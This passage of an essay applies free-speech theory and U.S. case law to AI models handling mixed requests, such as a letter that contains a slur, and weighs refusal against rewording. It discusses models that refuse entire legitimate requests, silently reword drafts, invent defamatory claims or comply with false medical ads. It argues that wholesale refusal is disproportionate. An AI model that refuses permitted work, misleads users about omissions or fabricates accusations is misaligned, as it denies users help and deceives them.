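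Ramsoomair accepts that the band's name may meet the second condition. Some listeners won't know that the band is reclaiming the slur, and casual repetition of the name can make the word seem ordinary. Good intentions don't prevent this, just as a hockey player who accidentally scores on his own net still gives the other team a goal. But the name doesn't meet the first condition, because it is essential to the band's statement about the slur. A polite substitute would leave the band with nothing to reclaim, so she would protect the name despite the possible harm.

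Ramsoomair argues that the football team's name meets both conditions. On the first, fans have said that the name honours Native Americans, or that it reminds them of tailgate parties and afternoons with their families. She replies that they could honour people, support the team and remember those afternoons under another name. On the second, the name refers to a racial group, and a national team spreads it widely through chants and T-shirts. She concludes that the slur is parasitic and that the law may regulate it.

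This comparison depends on how one describes each message. Ramsoomair describes the fans' message broadly, as honour or community pride, which many names could express. But if a fan says his message is loyalty to the name he grew up with, no other name can express it. The band's message could also be described broadly, as "Asian Americans reject this stereotype", which the band could say in a song. The best defence of her distinction is that the band's message is about the word itself, while honouring Native Americans has no particular connection to the word "Redskins". That seems right for fans who talk about honour, but less so for those who are attached to the name.

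The evidence of harm also has gaps. Ramsoomair cites a 2010 study by Chu Kim-Prieto and colleagues, which found that seeing a Native American sports mascot increased people's stereotyping of a different racial minority. Another study found that prejudiced people stereotyped more aggressively after seeing such imagery. These findings support the claim that mascots encourage stereotypes, but the studies didn't measure whether Native Americans then find it harder to get their ideas heard, which is the harm the second condition requires. They also concern mascots more than names.

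### Parasitic speech and non-essential elements

Parasitic speech overlaps with non-essential elements, but whether words are parasitic depends on what the speaker intends to communicate rather than on the speaker's legitimate aim. Suppose a patient writes a blog post warning people about a careless surgeon and includes the surgeon's home address. The address is non-essential because the warning works just as well without it. But it isn't parasitic, because the patient wants readers to know where the surgeon lives, and only the address tells them.

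The difference also affects what a rewording should keep. Suppose the tenant in case A wants her landlord to know that she despises her neighbour's ethnicity. Ramsoomair assumes that someone who has to give up a slur can still express racially motivated anger in other words. Her kind of rewording would therefore leave the tenant's contempt in the letter, while one that follows the five steps would remove it along with the slur.

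Parasitic speech is also not always open to regulation. None of the five cases meets both conditions. The tenant's letter has only one intended reader, so it hardly affects public discussion. The instructions in cases C and E could get people killed, but not by spreading stereotypes about a group. The invented bribe in case B concerns one official, and the slur in case D is essential to the novel. The post discussed earlier, which insults immigrants while arguing for lower immigration, is a better match because it addresses the public, targets a group and could make its argument without the insult. Ramsoomair gives the similar example of political campaigns, which may argue against immigration but don't need to portray whole groups as criminals or animals.

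She also says that regulation should depend on how speech affects people's development as thinkers, not on its content, its manner or the speaker's intent. She gives the example of Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that could be open to regulation if people used it only to stir up neo-Nazi feeling and the other conditions held. Rewording, by contrast, changes particular words, usually because of what they mean.

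This position is hard to defend in full. Regulating only speech about race, gender and similar categories restricts speech by its content. And nobody can tell whether a slur is parasitic without knowing what the speaker intended to communicate. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a speaker's good intentions don't cancel the harm his words do.

"Parasitic" has an older, different use in philosophy. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin applied it, without meaning it as a criticism, to words spoken on a stage or written in a poem. An actor who says "I promise" during a play hasn't promised anything, and the audience understands the line only because people make real promises elsewhere. In Austin's sense, the racist's line in case D is parasitic and the slur in the tenant's letter isn't, because the tenant means it. In Ramsoomair's sense, the slur is parasitic and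 the racist's line isn't. Shiffrin uses the word only in passing, when she says that using a kiss to send a message is parasitic on what a kiss normally expresses.

### Whether a sincere bigot has something to communicate

The first condition is hardest to apply to a sincere speaker. A man who shouts a slur in the street may be revealing exactly what he thinks, and people's ability to do that is very important in Shiffrin's theory. Ramsoomair raises this problem herself and gives two answers.

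Ramsoomair argues that sincerity should include some willingness to enter into a dialogue. She follows the philosopher Susan Brison, who compares this kind of speech to a slap in the face and argues that it can trigger an instinct to fight, flee or freeze, which rules out a reasoned reply. That may well be true, but it concerns the effect on the target, while the first condition concerns the speech's value to the speaker. Shiffrin also protects many speakers who don't want a reply. A diarist writes for herself, and a protester chanting outside a ministry may have no wish to debate. Ramsoomair makes room for them by requiring only that speech not be averse to dialogue. But then a bigot who shouts a slur and stays to argue could fairly claim to meet the requirement too.

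Shiffrin would also point out that the bigot can apologise, retract the slur or explain himself more clearly. This works better for someone who spoke in anger than for one who would happily say it again.

Ramsoomair's other, stronger answer is that even a sincere bigot can say what he thinks without the slur. She concedes that a slur may be the only way to convey racially motivated anger directly. How much he loses by avoiding the slur depends on what slurs convey, which philosophers of language still dispute. Jeshion (2026), for example, defends an expressivist theory of slurs against objections based on the work of Una Stojnić and Ernie Lepore. Roughly, expressivists think that a slur expresses an attitude such as contempt, much as a groan expresses pain. If they are right, someone who says "I despise these people" reports his contempt but doesn't express it in the same way.

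Shiffrin's theory allows for that loss. She grants that violence may occasionally convey the depth of someone's anger better than words could, but doesn't think people have an absolute right to make others fully understand them on every occasion. A harder problem for Ramsoomair is that listeners also have an interest in knowing whom they are dealing with. If a law makes a bigot choose milder words, people may think better of him than they should.

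### Whether the harm decides everything

Almost any sentence can be rephrased. If that is enough to meet the first condition for parasitic speech, nearly all speech meets it, and whether speech is parasitic then depends only on the harm.

The first condition still makes some difference in the case of the Slants, since Ramsoomair thinks the band's name may be harmful but protects it anyway. She also accepts that historical accuracy or the integrity of a work can justify a slur in a film or a book. In practice, the first condition exempts speakers who need the harmful words. It doesn't show that everybody else's words are worthless, so the case for regulating them has to rest on evidence of harm, which is thin.

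Ramsoomair hopes to avoid the usual weighing of free speech against other values, because both of her conditions concern people's development as thinkers. This makes the two sides easier to compare, but somebody still has to decide whether football fans lose less if the name changes than Native Americans lose if it stays.

Ramsoomair also considers whether her argument counts against Shiffrin. A critic might say that if a theory of free speech lets the government regulate slurs, its exceptions for lies and advertising must be too broad. She replies that a good theory can properly go beyond current law, as T. M. Scanlon has said in praise of Shiffrin's theory. But Scanlon's examples are education and freedom of association, where the theory would give people more rights. Using it to restrict speech needs a separate defence, which Ramsoomair bases on equal access to the benefits of speech.

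### Excluding speech for what it does

In *On Racist Hate Speech and the Scope of a Free Speech Principle*, Maitra and McGowan (2010) think some utterances fall outside free speech because of what they do, and don't ask whether the speaker could have used other words. When a boss says "You're fired", the words themselves end the job. When a woman offers a boy $10 to clear snow from her driveway, she becomes obliged to pay him if he does it. Nobody thinks free speech entitles her to break the agreement.

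Maitra and McGowan call these utterances obligation-enacting. Many ordinary remarks also create obligations. If a neighbour says "Nasty weather we're having", for example, politeness requires an answer. Maitra and McGowan therefore exclude only utterances that affect significant obligations. An obligation is significant if a person could face legal action for breaking it, as with a contract, or for carrying it out, as with an order to commit a crime.

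The account's clearest example is a restaurant owner who puts up a "Whites Only" sign. He may sincerely want to express a political opinion, but the sign also sets a policy of illegal segregation, so he can't defend it as free speech. Politer wording, such as "We reserve our tables for white guests," wouldn't help him because it would keep out the same people.

Maitra and McGowan apply this to racist hate speech only conditionally. The legal scholar Charles Lawrence argues that some racist speech marks people of colour as inferior and legitimises discrimination against them. If he is right, they argue, that speech changes people's obligations much as the restaurant owner's sign does, and free speech shouldn't cover it. They acknowledge that authority is a difficulty. The owner can set rules for his restaurant, but a stranger shouting in the street doesn't obviously have the power to set rules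 for anyone. The argument about conversational rules that Ramsoomair takes from McGowan's later work avoids this difficulty, but it also establishes less, because making a stereotype more acceptable in conversation is a much smaller change than barring somebody from a restaurant.

The two approaches would probably lead to different conclusions about the football team. Its name doesn't obviously require anybody to do anything, so it would be hard to exclude from free speech coverage on Maitra and McGowan's grounds, even if the team could easily find another. Nor do they assume that the government should regulate the speech they do exclude. Free speech doesn't cover scratching one's nose alone in an office, for example, but the state has other good reasons not to regulate that.

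### Who would apply the test

Ramsoomair proposes a legal test, so trademark examiners, legislators and judges would have to decide what a speaker wanted to communicate and whether other words would have worked. The trademark office's treatment of The Slants isn't encouraging. In her view, the office was right that good intentions don't remove the harm, but it refused a name the band needed.

In *Tam*, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that a law "mandating positivity" might silence dissent. Ramsoomair's test would let critics be as harsh as they liked if they used different words, so it wouldn't require anyone to be positive. But an official who dislikes a speaker may too readily decide that the speaker could have put it differently, and people who can't predict the ruling may say less. Ramsoomair thinks some hesitation is reasonable when speech reaches a large audience, concerns a category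 such as race and could make its point less harmfully. She admits that her qualifications may not fully remove this worry.

How much this matters depends on the penalty. A band that can't register its name can still perform under it, so a mistaken ruling only takes away some of its legal protection against imitators. Under a criminal law, the same mistake could put a musician in jail for choosing a word he had good reason to use.

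## Whether the account applies to model outputs

Ramsoomair developed her account of parasitic speech for people who choose their own words. When the tenant in case A asks for a letter, the model chooses most of the words, and a company has trained it to avoid some. The account applies to model outputs only if the missing words would serve somebody's interests as a thinker and whoever withholds the words owes those interests some respect. Otherwise the tenant has no more reason to complain than if a friend had declined to help.

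The interests could belong to the model, the user who reads its answer, the user who sends or publishes its text, or the developer. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown considers each as a possible holder of free-speech rights. Most other writers on the subject are American lawyers arguing about the First Amendment. Their arguments often depend on the wording of a constitution, but they also bear on who loses something when a model leaves a word out.

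### The model

Some philosophers think an AI system could be an agent. Christian List, whose work Brown discusses, would count a system as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to interact with its surroundings based on both. But he doubts that such an agent would have rights of its own, because he thinks current computers aren't conscious. Brown notes that this is uncertain. Eric Schwitzgebel, for instance, argues that neither experts nor the public know whether AI systems are conscious, and that they probably won't find out soon.

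Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that AI systems can't make assertions. As Brown explains their view, a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction her. A person who tells a falsehood can lose credibility, which is bad for her. If a thermometer gives false readings, people stop relying on it, but the thermometer is no worse off. Butlin and Viebahn accept that a language model, unlike a thermometer, may respond to negative feedback, but they think losing credibility isn't bad for the model either. On this view, the volunteer in case B accuses the official by posting the claim about the invented bribe, and the model that wrote it hasn't accused him of anything.

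The argument assumes that nothing is bad for a model, so anyone who takes Schwitzgebel's uncertainty seriously should also be somewhat unsure of the conclusion. Scholars also disagree about whether models can endorse what they write. Tim Wu argued in 2013 that speaking machines only help other people communicate, because they can't identify with the information they handle. Garvey replied that people also say many things out of unconscious emotion. Brown sides with Wu because people can endorse or reject their words afterwards, even if they often don't. This ability is also central to Shiffrin's theory.

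Who is right makes little difference to the tenant. If a model had a right to free speech, that right would presumably cover leaving out a slur as well as writing one. The model might then have a complaint against a developer that trained it to avoid the word, but the tenant wouldn't.

### The user as a reader

The usual defence of AI output starts with the people who want to read it. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), whom Brown quotes, note that citizens increasingly use AI systems to find and combine information, and argue that the right to receive speech justifies protecting these sources. For example, a law against AI output on abortion or climate change would keep users from hearing arguments they might find persuasive.

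Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, reaches a similar conclusion from a 1972 case in which the U.S. government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist invited to lecture. As a foreigner seeking to enter the country, Mandel had no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court accepted that the academics who wanted to hear him did. The government still won, on narrow grounds related to its power to exclude foreigners. Sunstein relies on the Court's recognition of the listeners' rights. In his view, AI, like a toaster, has no rights, but a law that stopped it from criticising the president would violate its users' rights.

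Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, worries that this kind of reasoning would make AI safety laws very hard to defend in court. He argues that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through a model's output. A model's answer is no more the user's speech than a human's answer to her question would be, and no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. Salib still thinks users have some protection, because reading AI output is like listening to a speaker who lacks rights, and because models can be tools for speech, as loudspeakers are. But laws that regulate listening or loudspeakers face easier tests than laws that regulate speech itself.

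Sunstein and Salib both give weight to the listener and disagree mainly about how much a government must prove before it can restrict output. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, give the listener much less weight. They argue that speech requires somebody who intends to convey something. A black armband worn in protest is speech, while a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor isn't. They conclude that because models intend nothing, their output isn't speech, and users generally have little or no right to receive it. Similarly, a city can remove a rock from a park even if somebody finds a profound message in its shape.

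The rock example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that whatever carries meaning must be speech, but a weaker reply to a person who needs an answer, because nobody could have learned their legal rights from the rock. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, gives the example of a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights. On Shiffrin's theory, the tenant has an interest in knowing the truth about her situation, whether or not the law counts the answer as speech. Brown also connects the user's interest in information with theories like Shiffrin's, and thinks it would be hasty to rule out that models can help people develop as thinkers.

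That interest covers most of what a model might tell her, but it hardly covers the slur. The model can answer her whole question by explaining what the landlord must do about noise, without repeating the word she used for her neighbour. If it refuses because her question contained the word, she doesn't get that explanation.

Even a strong right to information wouldn't settle what a government should do about such refusals. Brown discusses Marciel (2023), who thinks citizens in a democracy have a right to be well informed. This could mean that governments should leave information providers alone, or that they should step in. Brown notes that, on the second reading, the right might justify laws that force chatbots to answer questions on controversial topics.

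### The user as a writer

Once the tenant signs and sends the letter, it seems natural to call it her speech. Sunstein would agree, since he thinks that a government that bans a text produced with AI is regulating the person who used the AI, and that the AI is merely that person's instrument.

Sarah Fisher (2025) is more doubtful. As Brown reports her argument, even a detailed prompt leaves many small wording decisions to the model, so the user has too little control to be the sole author. Fisher concludes that AI-generated content lacks the expressive value of human content, shouldn't get the same protection, and should carry a label. She makes an exception for a user who adopts the text as his own, for example by pasting it into a post, because the post then gets its free-speech value from his autonomy. Brown suspects that this exception undermines the rule. If pasting a paragraph counts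 as adopting it, posting a deepfake presumably does too, and Fisher's labeling requirement would then cover very little.

Adoption seems the right idea for the tenant's letter, because she reads it, signs it and has to answer for it. It also suggests that the letter becomes hers only when she accepts it. Until then she hasn't told the landlord anything, so a model that leaves out the slur hasn't cut a word from her speech. She can still use the draft, change it or throw it away. This argument depends on her knowing what is in the draft, so it is a poor defence of silent rewording.

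Fisher's emphasis on control, however, implies that the slur is the part of the letter that is most clearly the tenant's, since she supplied it and the model chose nearly every word around it. Yet the slur is the only thing that a rewording removes. The volunteer likewise supplied the invented bribe in case B. Showing that the words belong to the user is therefore not enough to show that a model should write them. That also depends on what the words do for the user and how they affect others.

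A recent ruling from Montana treats people who publish AI-made material as speakers. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026), a state law bans deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. A former state lawmaker and his political action committee challenged it after mailers depicting candidates with pride flags drew complaints. Federal judge Susan Watters found that the law would probably violate their First Amendment rights, partly because of how it exempts satire and parody. Her order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs.

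### The developer

Texas and Florida passed laws limiting how social media companies could moderate political content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to lower courts for technical reasons, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their guidelines to decide what to show and in what order. Brown thinks that if this is right, a developer arguably also makes an expressive choice when it stops its chatbot from writing certain things. Volokh and his co-authors add that developers train models to produce some kinds of content and avoid others. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, extends the claim to how a developer selects training data, instructs the model and filters its replies.

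Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, thinks that current doctrine protects AI-generated content and that courts will probably strike down laws that regulate what platforms carry or refuse. She regards this as a problem because the doctrine began as a way to secure public participation in democracy, and she fears it has become a general veto on laws that would protect that participation.

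Atkinson and colleagues reply that developers themselves deny that outputs are their speech. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views. They also argue that adding a minor filter can't turn a model's output into speech, because every developer could then get constitutional protection with very little effort. Brown instead applies a 1974 Supreme Court test, under which conduct is expressive only if somebody intends it to convey a message that an audience would recognise. A guardrail against sexual conversations might not convey any message to the user who encounters it.

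Both views can be partly right. A developer that trains its model not to write slurs may well be taking a position, much as a newspaper does with its house style, even if the thousands of letters the model writes aren't the developer's opinions. But users can only recognise the position if the model behaves consistently. OpenAI's position would have been hard to identify from two replies ChatGPT gave Sunstein on the same day in April 2023. It declined to write an advertisement falsely claiming that chocolate brownies prevent cancer, but wrote one claiming that aspirin does after he added that the request was "for fun".

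Judges have continued to disagree about platforms since *Moody*. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Florida, Robert Hinkle, again described content moderation as protected while refusing to rule for either side without a trial. In August, Judge Edward Davila declined to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that Davila compared these feeds to a mirror that shows users their own interests, and contrasted them with community guidelines, which embody the company's moral judgements. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises this distinction.

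Davila's ruling wasn't about chatbots. If courts applied it to them, the developer would, oddly, have a better constitutional claim to leave out the slur than to write the letter. This is because a guardrail against slurs resembles a community guideline, while a letter written to the tenant's specifications resembles a personalised feed.

### Where the courts stand

The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech didn't settle the question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app offers chats with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed and, as Lyons reports, said only that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. According to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles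 AI chatbot suit*, the parties then settled, and an order of January 7, 2026 confirmed the dismissal. People on both sides of the debate cite the case, but Conway left open whether a fuller record would have changed her mind.

A Delaware case comes closer to case B. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products falsely told users that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that in July Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his suit. Google doesn't claim that the statements were true. The decision establishes fairly little, because at this stage Delaware requires only that the allegations be conceivable. But it fits Sunstein's point that libel has no more protection when AI produces it than when a person does. If he is right, judges can decide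 many cases about harmful output without settling whether output in general is speech.

Other disputes are still under way. Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reports that a widow has told a federal court the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Masnick and Gellis cover a suit that xAI, the developer of Grok, filed in July 2026 against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to undress people. Masnick condemns the tools but thinks the ban is far too broad. FIRE objects on similar grounds to a California law that, from July 2027, will limit what companion chatbots may tell minors, including "excessive praise or flattery".

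All these disputes concern what a government may forbid or punish. Resolving them would not give the tenant a right to have a private company's model write the slur for her.

### Private refusal and state censorship

The First Amendment restrains governments. Claude and ChatGPT are companies' products, so when one of them declines to write a slur, the user can't complain of state censorship. The law may even protect the refusal if the company's guardrails are its own expression. But a legal right to refuse doesn't make a refusal reasonable.

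State pressure can also cause a private refusal. The Supreme Court treats a court's award of damages over speech as an exercise of government power, and FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Developers can't check every reply the way a newspaper can check every sentence before printing, so FIRE expects those facing broad liability to block whole subjects. FIRE campaigns against such liability, but if its forecast is correct, fear of lawsuits would push developers towards refusing mixed requests outright, because a refusal carries less legal risk than a rewording that might go wrong.

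Many philosophers think some private companies owe their users a duty like the one governments owe citizens. Brown reports several versions of the argument, all about social media. Large platforms control much of the public's attention and exercise something like legal power over what users post. Matthew Kramer argues that any company running a public forum must respect freedom of expression. Chris Bousquet thinks platforms that moderate by viewpoint deny people an equal chance of political influence. Brown himself argues that hiding a post can wrong its author as much as deleting it, because people mostly speak to be heard.

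The argument is much weaker when applied to chatbots, because a chatbot, unlike a platform, doesn't usually stand between a speaker and her audience. The tenant can type the slur into her letter and send it, and her landlord will read it just as he would have if the model had written it. The developer has withheld only help with writing, and people don't normally owe each other help with an insult.

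It is reasonable to tell users to write the text themselves when only one word is at issue, but not always when it is a whole letter. Someone who has difficulty writing English, or whose disability makes typing slow, may depend on the model to write a letter of complaint. If a handful of companies supply the writing assistants in most email programs and word processors, and they all avoid the same subjects, changing provider won't help that person. Brown cites Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), who argue that developers' content policies restrict far more than international human rights standards would justify.

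Developers therefore probably have a weak duty not to deny people help with legitimate tasks without a good reason, and in particular not to deny it because of their political views. The duty grows with users' dependence and with the developer's share of the market. It doesn't require a model to supply every word a user asks for. A developer still fulfils it if its model leaves out the tenant's slur and helps with the rest of her request, but not if the model refuses to help her at all.

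### The two conditions in answers and drafts

One of Ramsoomair's two conditions, a lack of communicative value, only makes sense if there is a person with something to communicate. The other, harm to others as thinkers, doesn't require such a person because it doesn't depend on what the speaker intended. A slur in a model's output could therefore do this kind of harm even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that a model never asserts anything.

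Applying the value condition to a model therefore requires deciding whose communication the condition concerns. The user is mainly a reader when a model answers her question, but she is about to become the speaker when it drafts a text that she will send or publish. The table shows how this difference changes cases A, B and D.

| Case | The model answers a question | The model drafts a text for the user |
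|---|---|---|
| A, landlord letter | The tenant asks how to complain and wants the slur in the answer. The slur tells her nothing, and only she reads it. | The slur becomes hers when she sends the letter. Her complaint doesn't need it, and only the landlord reads it. |
| B, campaign post | The volunteer asks what is wrong with the road plan, and the answer includes an invented bribe. It misinforms him and may damage one official. | He knows the claim is false, and his argument works without it. Many people read it, but it still concerns one official. |
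| D, historical novel | The writer asks which slur such a man would have used. The word is the answer. | The line of dialogue fails without the word, so it has communicative value however many people read it. |

In case A, the slur meets the value condition most clearly when it appears in the model's answer, since there it isn't the tenant's expression and adds nothing to what she learns. She may enjoy having the model join in, but that doesn't inform her. It is less clear that the slur meets the harm condition in either column. On McGowan's account of conversation, it is quite plausible that a model's casual use of the slur makes the tenant more willing to use it herself, but one exchange has only a tiny effect on public discussion.

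In an example from Sunstein that helps with case B, a man named Jones asks ChatGPT for a libelous statement about his neighbour. If Jones keeps the text to himself, nobody has been libelled. If he posts it, his liability depends largely on whether he knew it was false or didn't care. The volunteer in case B knows the bribe is made up, so he is the one who wrongs the official, by publishing the story. If he instead asks an honest question and the model invents the bribe, he is deceived too, and may repeat the story in good faith. In both situations, the reason to leave the bribe out is that it is a lie about somebody, and the harm condition adds almost nothing.

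The slur in case D fails the value condition in both columns, so under the account the writer has a claim to it. If he asks what word the man would have used, a model that replies "an offensive term" leaves his question unanswered.

Ramsoomair's account is useful for a model because it considers one element at a time. In case A, this answers the tenant's most likely objection, that leaving out the slur stops her from saying what she wants to say. The account alone doesn't give a model a reason to remove anything, since many unnecessary words are harmless. The reason has to come from the harm, and in case A the insult to the neighbour is reason enough, even if public discussion doesn't suffer.

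The account gives a model no reason to refuse the rest of the letter. The dates, the hours and the demand that the landlord act all help the tenant communicate, and they don't make anybody less credible. Refusing the whole request withholds them along with the slur. Since the account rests on people's interest in expressing their thoughts and learning from others, it counts against refusing. A developer that wants its model to refuse anyway would need another reason, such as the risk that the model will fail to remove all of the harm.

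### Whether scale changes the harm

A chatbot's conversations are mostly private, so each has little effect on public discussion. But FIRE puts a chatbot's potential audience at almost half of American adults, and a single training decision affects all of them. If a popular model wrote slurs on request, the letters could together make the words seem more ordinary, even if each letter had only one reader. This combined effect is a better argument for applying the harm condition to case A than anything in the letter itself.

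However, it has some weak points. Football fans who chant a team's name hear thousands of others chanting it, which shows them that the name is acceptable. But the tenant doesn't see what the model writes for other tenants, though she may learn from the news or from friends that it will write such things. The people who request slurs also tend to know and use them already. A count of users therefore doesn't measure what matters, which is how many slurs reach people who wouldn't otherwise have encountered them.

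The Starbuck case shows how difficult it is to measure this kind of reach. Starbuck alleges in his complaint that false statements about him went to 2,843,917 users. That figure came from Google's AI, and Google argues that it is unreliable, noting that Starbuck accuses the same AI of getting facts wrong elsewhere in the complaint. Even an accurate figure would mainly measure damage to one man's reputation. Reaching more people makes a libel worse, but the harm is still different from the harm to a group's credibility that Ramsoomair describes.

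AI also makes some harms easier to produce. Brown observes that until recently most people could only claim that a politician served a foreign power, whereas now they can make a realistic video of him bowing to its leader. The volunteer in case B could ask for a forged bank statement to support the bribery accusation. The forgery would give a model a stronger reason to leave the accusation out, but the argument about the road would be just as legitimate.

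The effects of a model's omissions also grow with its use. Mei worries about communicative power concentrated in a few companies, and a habit of removing offensive words is a form of that power. An editor who wrongly cuts the slur from case D weakens one novel, but a widely used model with the same habit would weaken the dialogue of every novelist who asked it for such a scene and didn't notice the omission or couldn't get the word put back.

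## Comparing refusal with less restrictive replies

The argument for rewording the tenant's letter is that it prevents the same harm as refusing and burdens her less. Courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech. They look for a less restrictive alternative, meaning a measure that would prevent the harm about as well as the law does but burden people less.

### The least restrictive means

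American judges apply the test most strictly to laws that single out speech for its content. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that such a law is the least speech-restrictive way to serve a compelling interest (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

In the 1990s, American cable companies scrambled their sex channels so that only subscribers could watch them, but pictures or sound sometimes reached other homes. A 1996 law required the companies either to block these channels completely for non-subscribers or to show them only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Better scrambling was expensive, so most companies chose the night hours, and adults who wanted the channels lost them for two-thirds of the day. The law also let any household have a channel blocked for free on request.

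The Supreme Court struck down the restriction in 2000 by five votes to four. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* explains, the law restricted speech by its content although a less restrictive way of protecting children was available. The government objected that fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for blocking. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Kennedy considered three explanations: blocking might not work well, parents might not have heard of it, or the problem might be smaller than the government had supposed. Only the first would have saved the law, and the government hadn't proved it. Kennedy wrote that free expression prevails when the evidence is evenly balanced, as it was here.

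The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) concerned a law that made commercial websites liable to a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors. Websites had a defense if they checked visitors' ages, for example by credit card. The Court voted 5–4 to keep the law on hold because filtering software on home computers looked less restrictive and possibly more effective. Adults could switch filters off, and filters could also block foreign websites, which one witness thought supplied 40% of the material. A commission set up by Congress had given filters scores of 6.5 and 7.4 for effectiveness, compared with 5.5 and 5.9 for age checks.

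Filters let some pornography through and blocked some harmless pages. But the majority said the government had to show that filters worked less well than the law, not just that they had flaws. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, objected to this comparison because families already had filters when Congress acted, and children were still seeing pornography. He argued that relying on filters therefore meant doing nothing new, which is always less restrictive than doing something. He also refused to count what filters might achieve if the government spent heavily on better software and on training parents, because he thought almost any alternative would work with enough money.

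Both sides of this dispute are useful for judging a model. Breyer is right that the alternative has to be real, so a developer can't compare refusal with the flawless rewording that a better model might write next year. The majority is also right that one bad rewording doesn't show that refusal is better. Refusals fail too, so the developer has to compare how often each fails.

American courts don't always require the least restrictive means. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas upheld the law even on the assumption that filters would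 protect children equally well or better. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan thought the law might well pass strict scrutiny, but that Texas should have to choose a way of protecting children that restricts adults less if one exists.

Thomas justified the easier test by distinguishing age checks from outright bans. The earlier laws had kept adults away from material they had a right to see, whereas adults in Texas could still see it after proving their age. Neither test binds a private developer, but the distinction fits mixed requests quite well. Refusing the tenant's letter resembles a ban, because it withholds the dates and hours, which nobody objects to. Rewording the letter burdens the tenant less and still reaches the same result, so it needs less justification.

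### Necessity and proportionality

Canada's Supreme Court stated the requirement more generally in *R v. Oakes* (1986), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Under the court's test, a measure that limits a right must be rationally connected to its objective, must impair the right "as little as possible", and must not have effects out of proportion to the objective. The philosopher Jeffrey Howard, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, treats necessity and proportionality as separate requirements. A restriction is unnecessary if something milder would work, but even when nothing milder would work, it is disproportionate if it does too much harm.

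A refusal can fail either requirement while meeting the other. In case C, working instructions could get people killed, and preventing that matters more than keeping one scene. Refusing would be proportionate, but it is unnecessary if a vague scene prevents the same deaths. In case D, some readers may dislike seeing the slur, and only leaving it out would spare them. Leaving it out is therefore necessary for that purpose, but disproportionate, because it ruins the scene to prevent mild discomfort. Kennedy made a similar point in the Playboy case, writing that when a law only protects people's sensibilities, the right to speak generally prevails even if the government has no milder option.

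Howard gives a common argument that speech bans are unnecessary because people can answer harmful speech instead. In case B, the official could publicly deny taking the bribe. But Howard notes that the argument depends on how well such answers work and how much they burden the people who have to give them. A denial may reach fewer readers than the accusation did, and the official has to spend his time on a story the volunteer made up. Leaving the bribe out of the post deprives the volunteer of nothing he has a right to, so it is the better way to prevent the harm.

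Howard distinguishes narrow from wide proportionality. A restriction is narrowly proportionate if the people it targets are liable to bear its burdens, for instance because they had a duty not to say what it forbids. It is widely proportionate if its burdens on everyone else are also acceptable. The tenant owes it to her neighbour not to call him by a slur, so she has little to complain about if she loses that word, but her duty doesn't extend to the rest of the letter.

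Refusals also burden people who want nothing harmful. A model that refuses every request containing a slur will turn away a woman who is recording what her employer called her. Other people may then avoid using the model for anything similar. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and Howard describes a standard response, which is to restrict less speech than is actually harmful so that legitimate speakers have some room for error. A developer could do the same by allowing some borderline insults, but this would be reckless with bomb instructions, where one mistake may do more harm than wrongly refusing many requests.

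### Four questions for a model

A developer or a model can turn these requirements into four questions about any alternative to refusing:

1. Does it prevent the harm about as well as a refusal would?
2. Does it burden the user less?
3. Is it honest?
4. Can this model do it reliably?

The effectiveness of a rewording has to be judged against that of a refusal, because a refusal doesn't prevent everything either. The tenant can add the slur herself after either reply, so open rewording is almost as effective as refusing. In case C, a refusal does keep the instructions from the novelist, and a rewording is as effective only if the scene contains nothing that a reader could follow.

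The burden on the user includes the text she doesn't get, the time she spends arguing with the model or finding another one, the loss of control over her own words, and the risk of sending something without knowing what is in it. Honesty rules differ between developers, but a reply that leads her to believe nothing was left out does poorly under any of them.

Reliability is mainly for the developer to assess. During a conversation, a model can reread its draft and remove a detail it missed, but it can't find out how often its vague scenes are usable. The developer can test thousands of them before release. If the model often leaves the right materials in the scene, open rewording isn't an option for that model.

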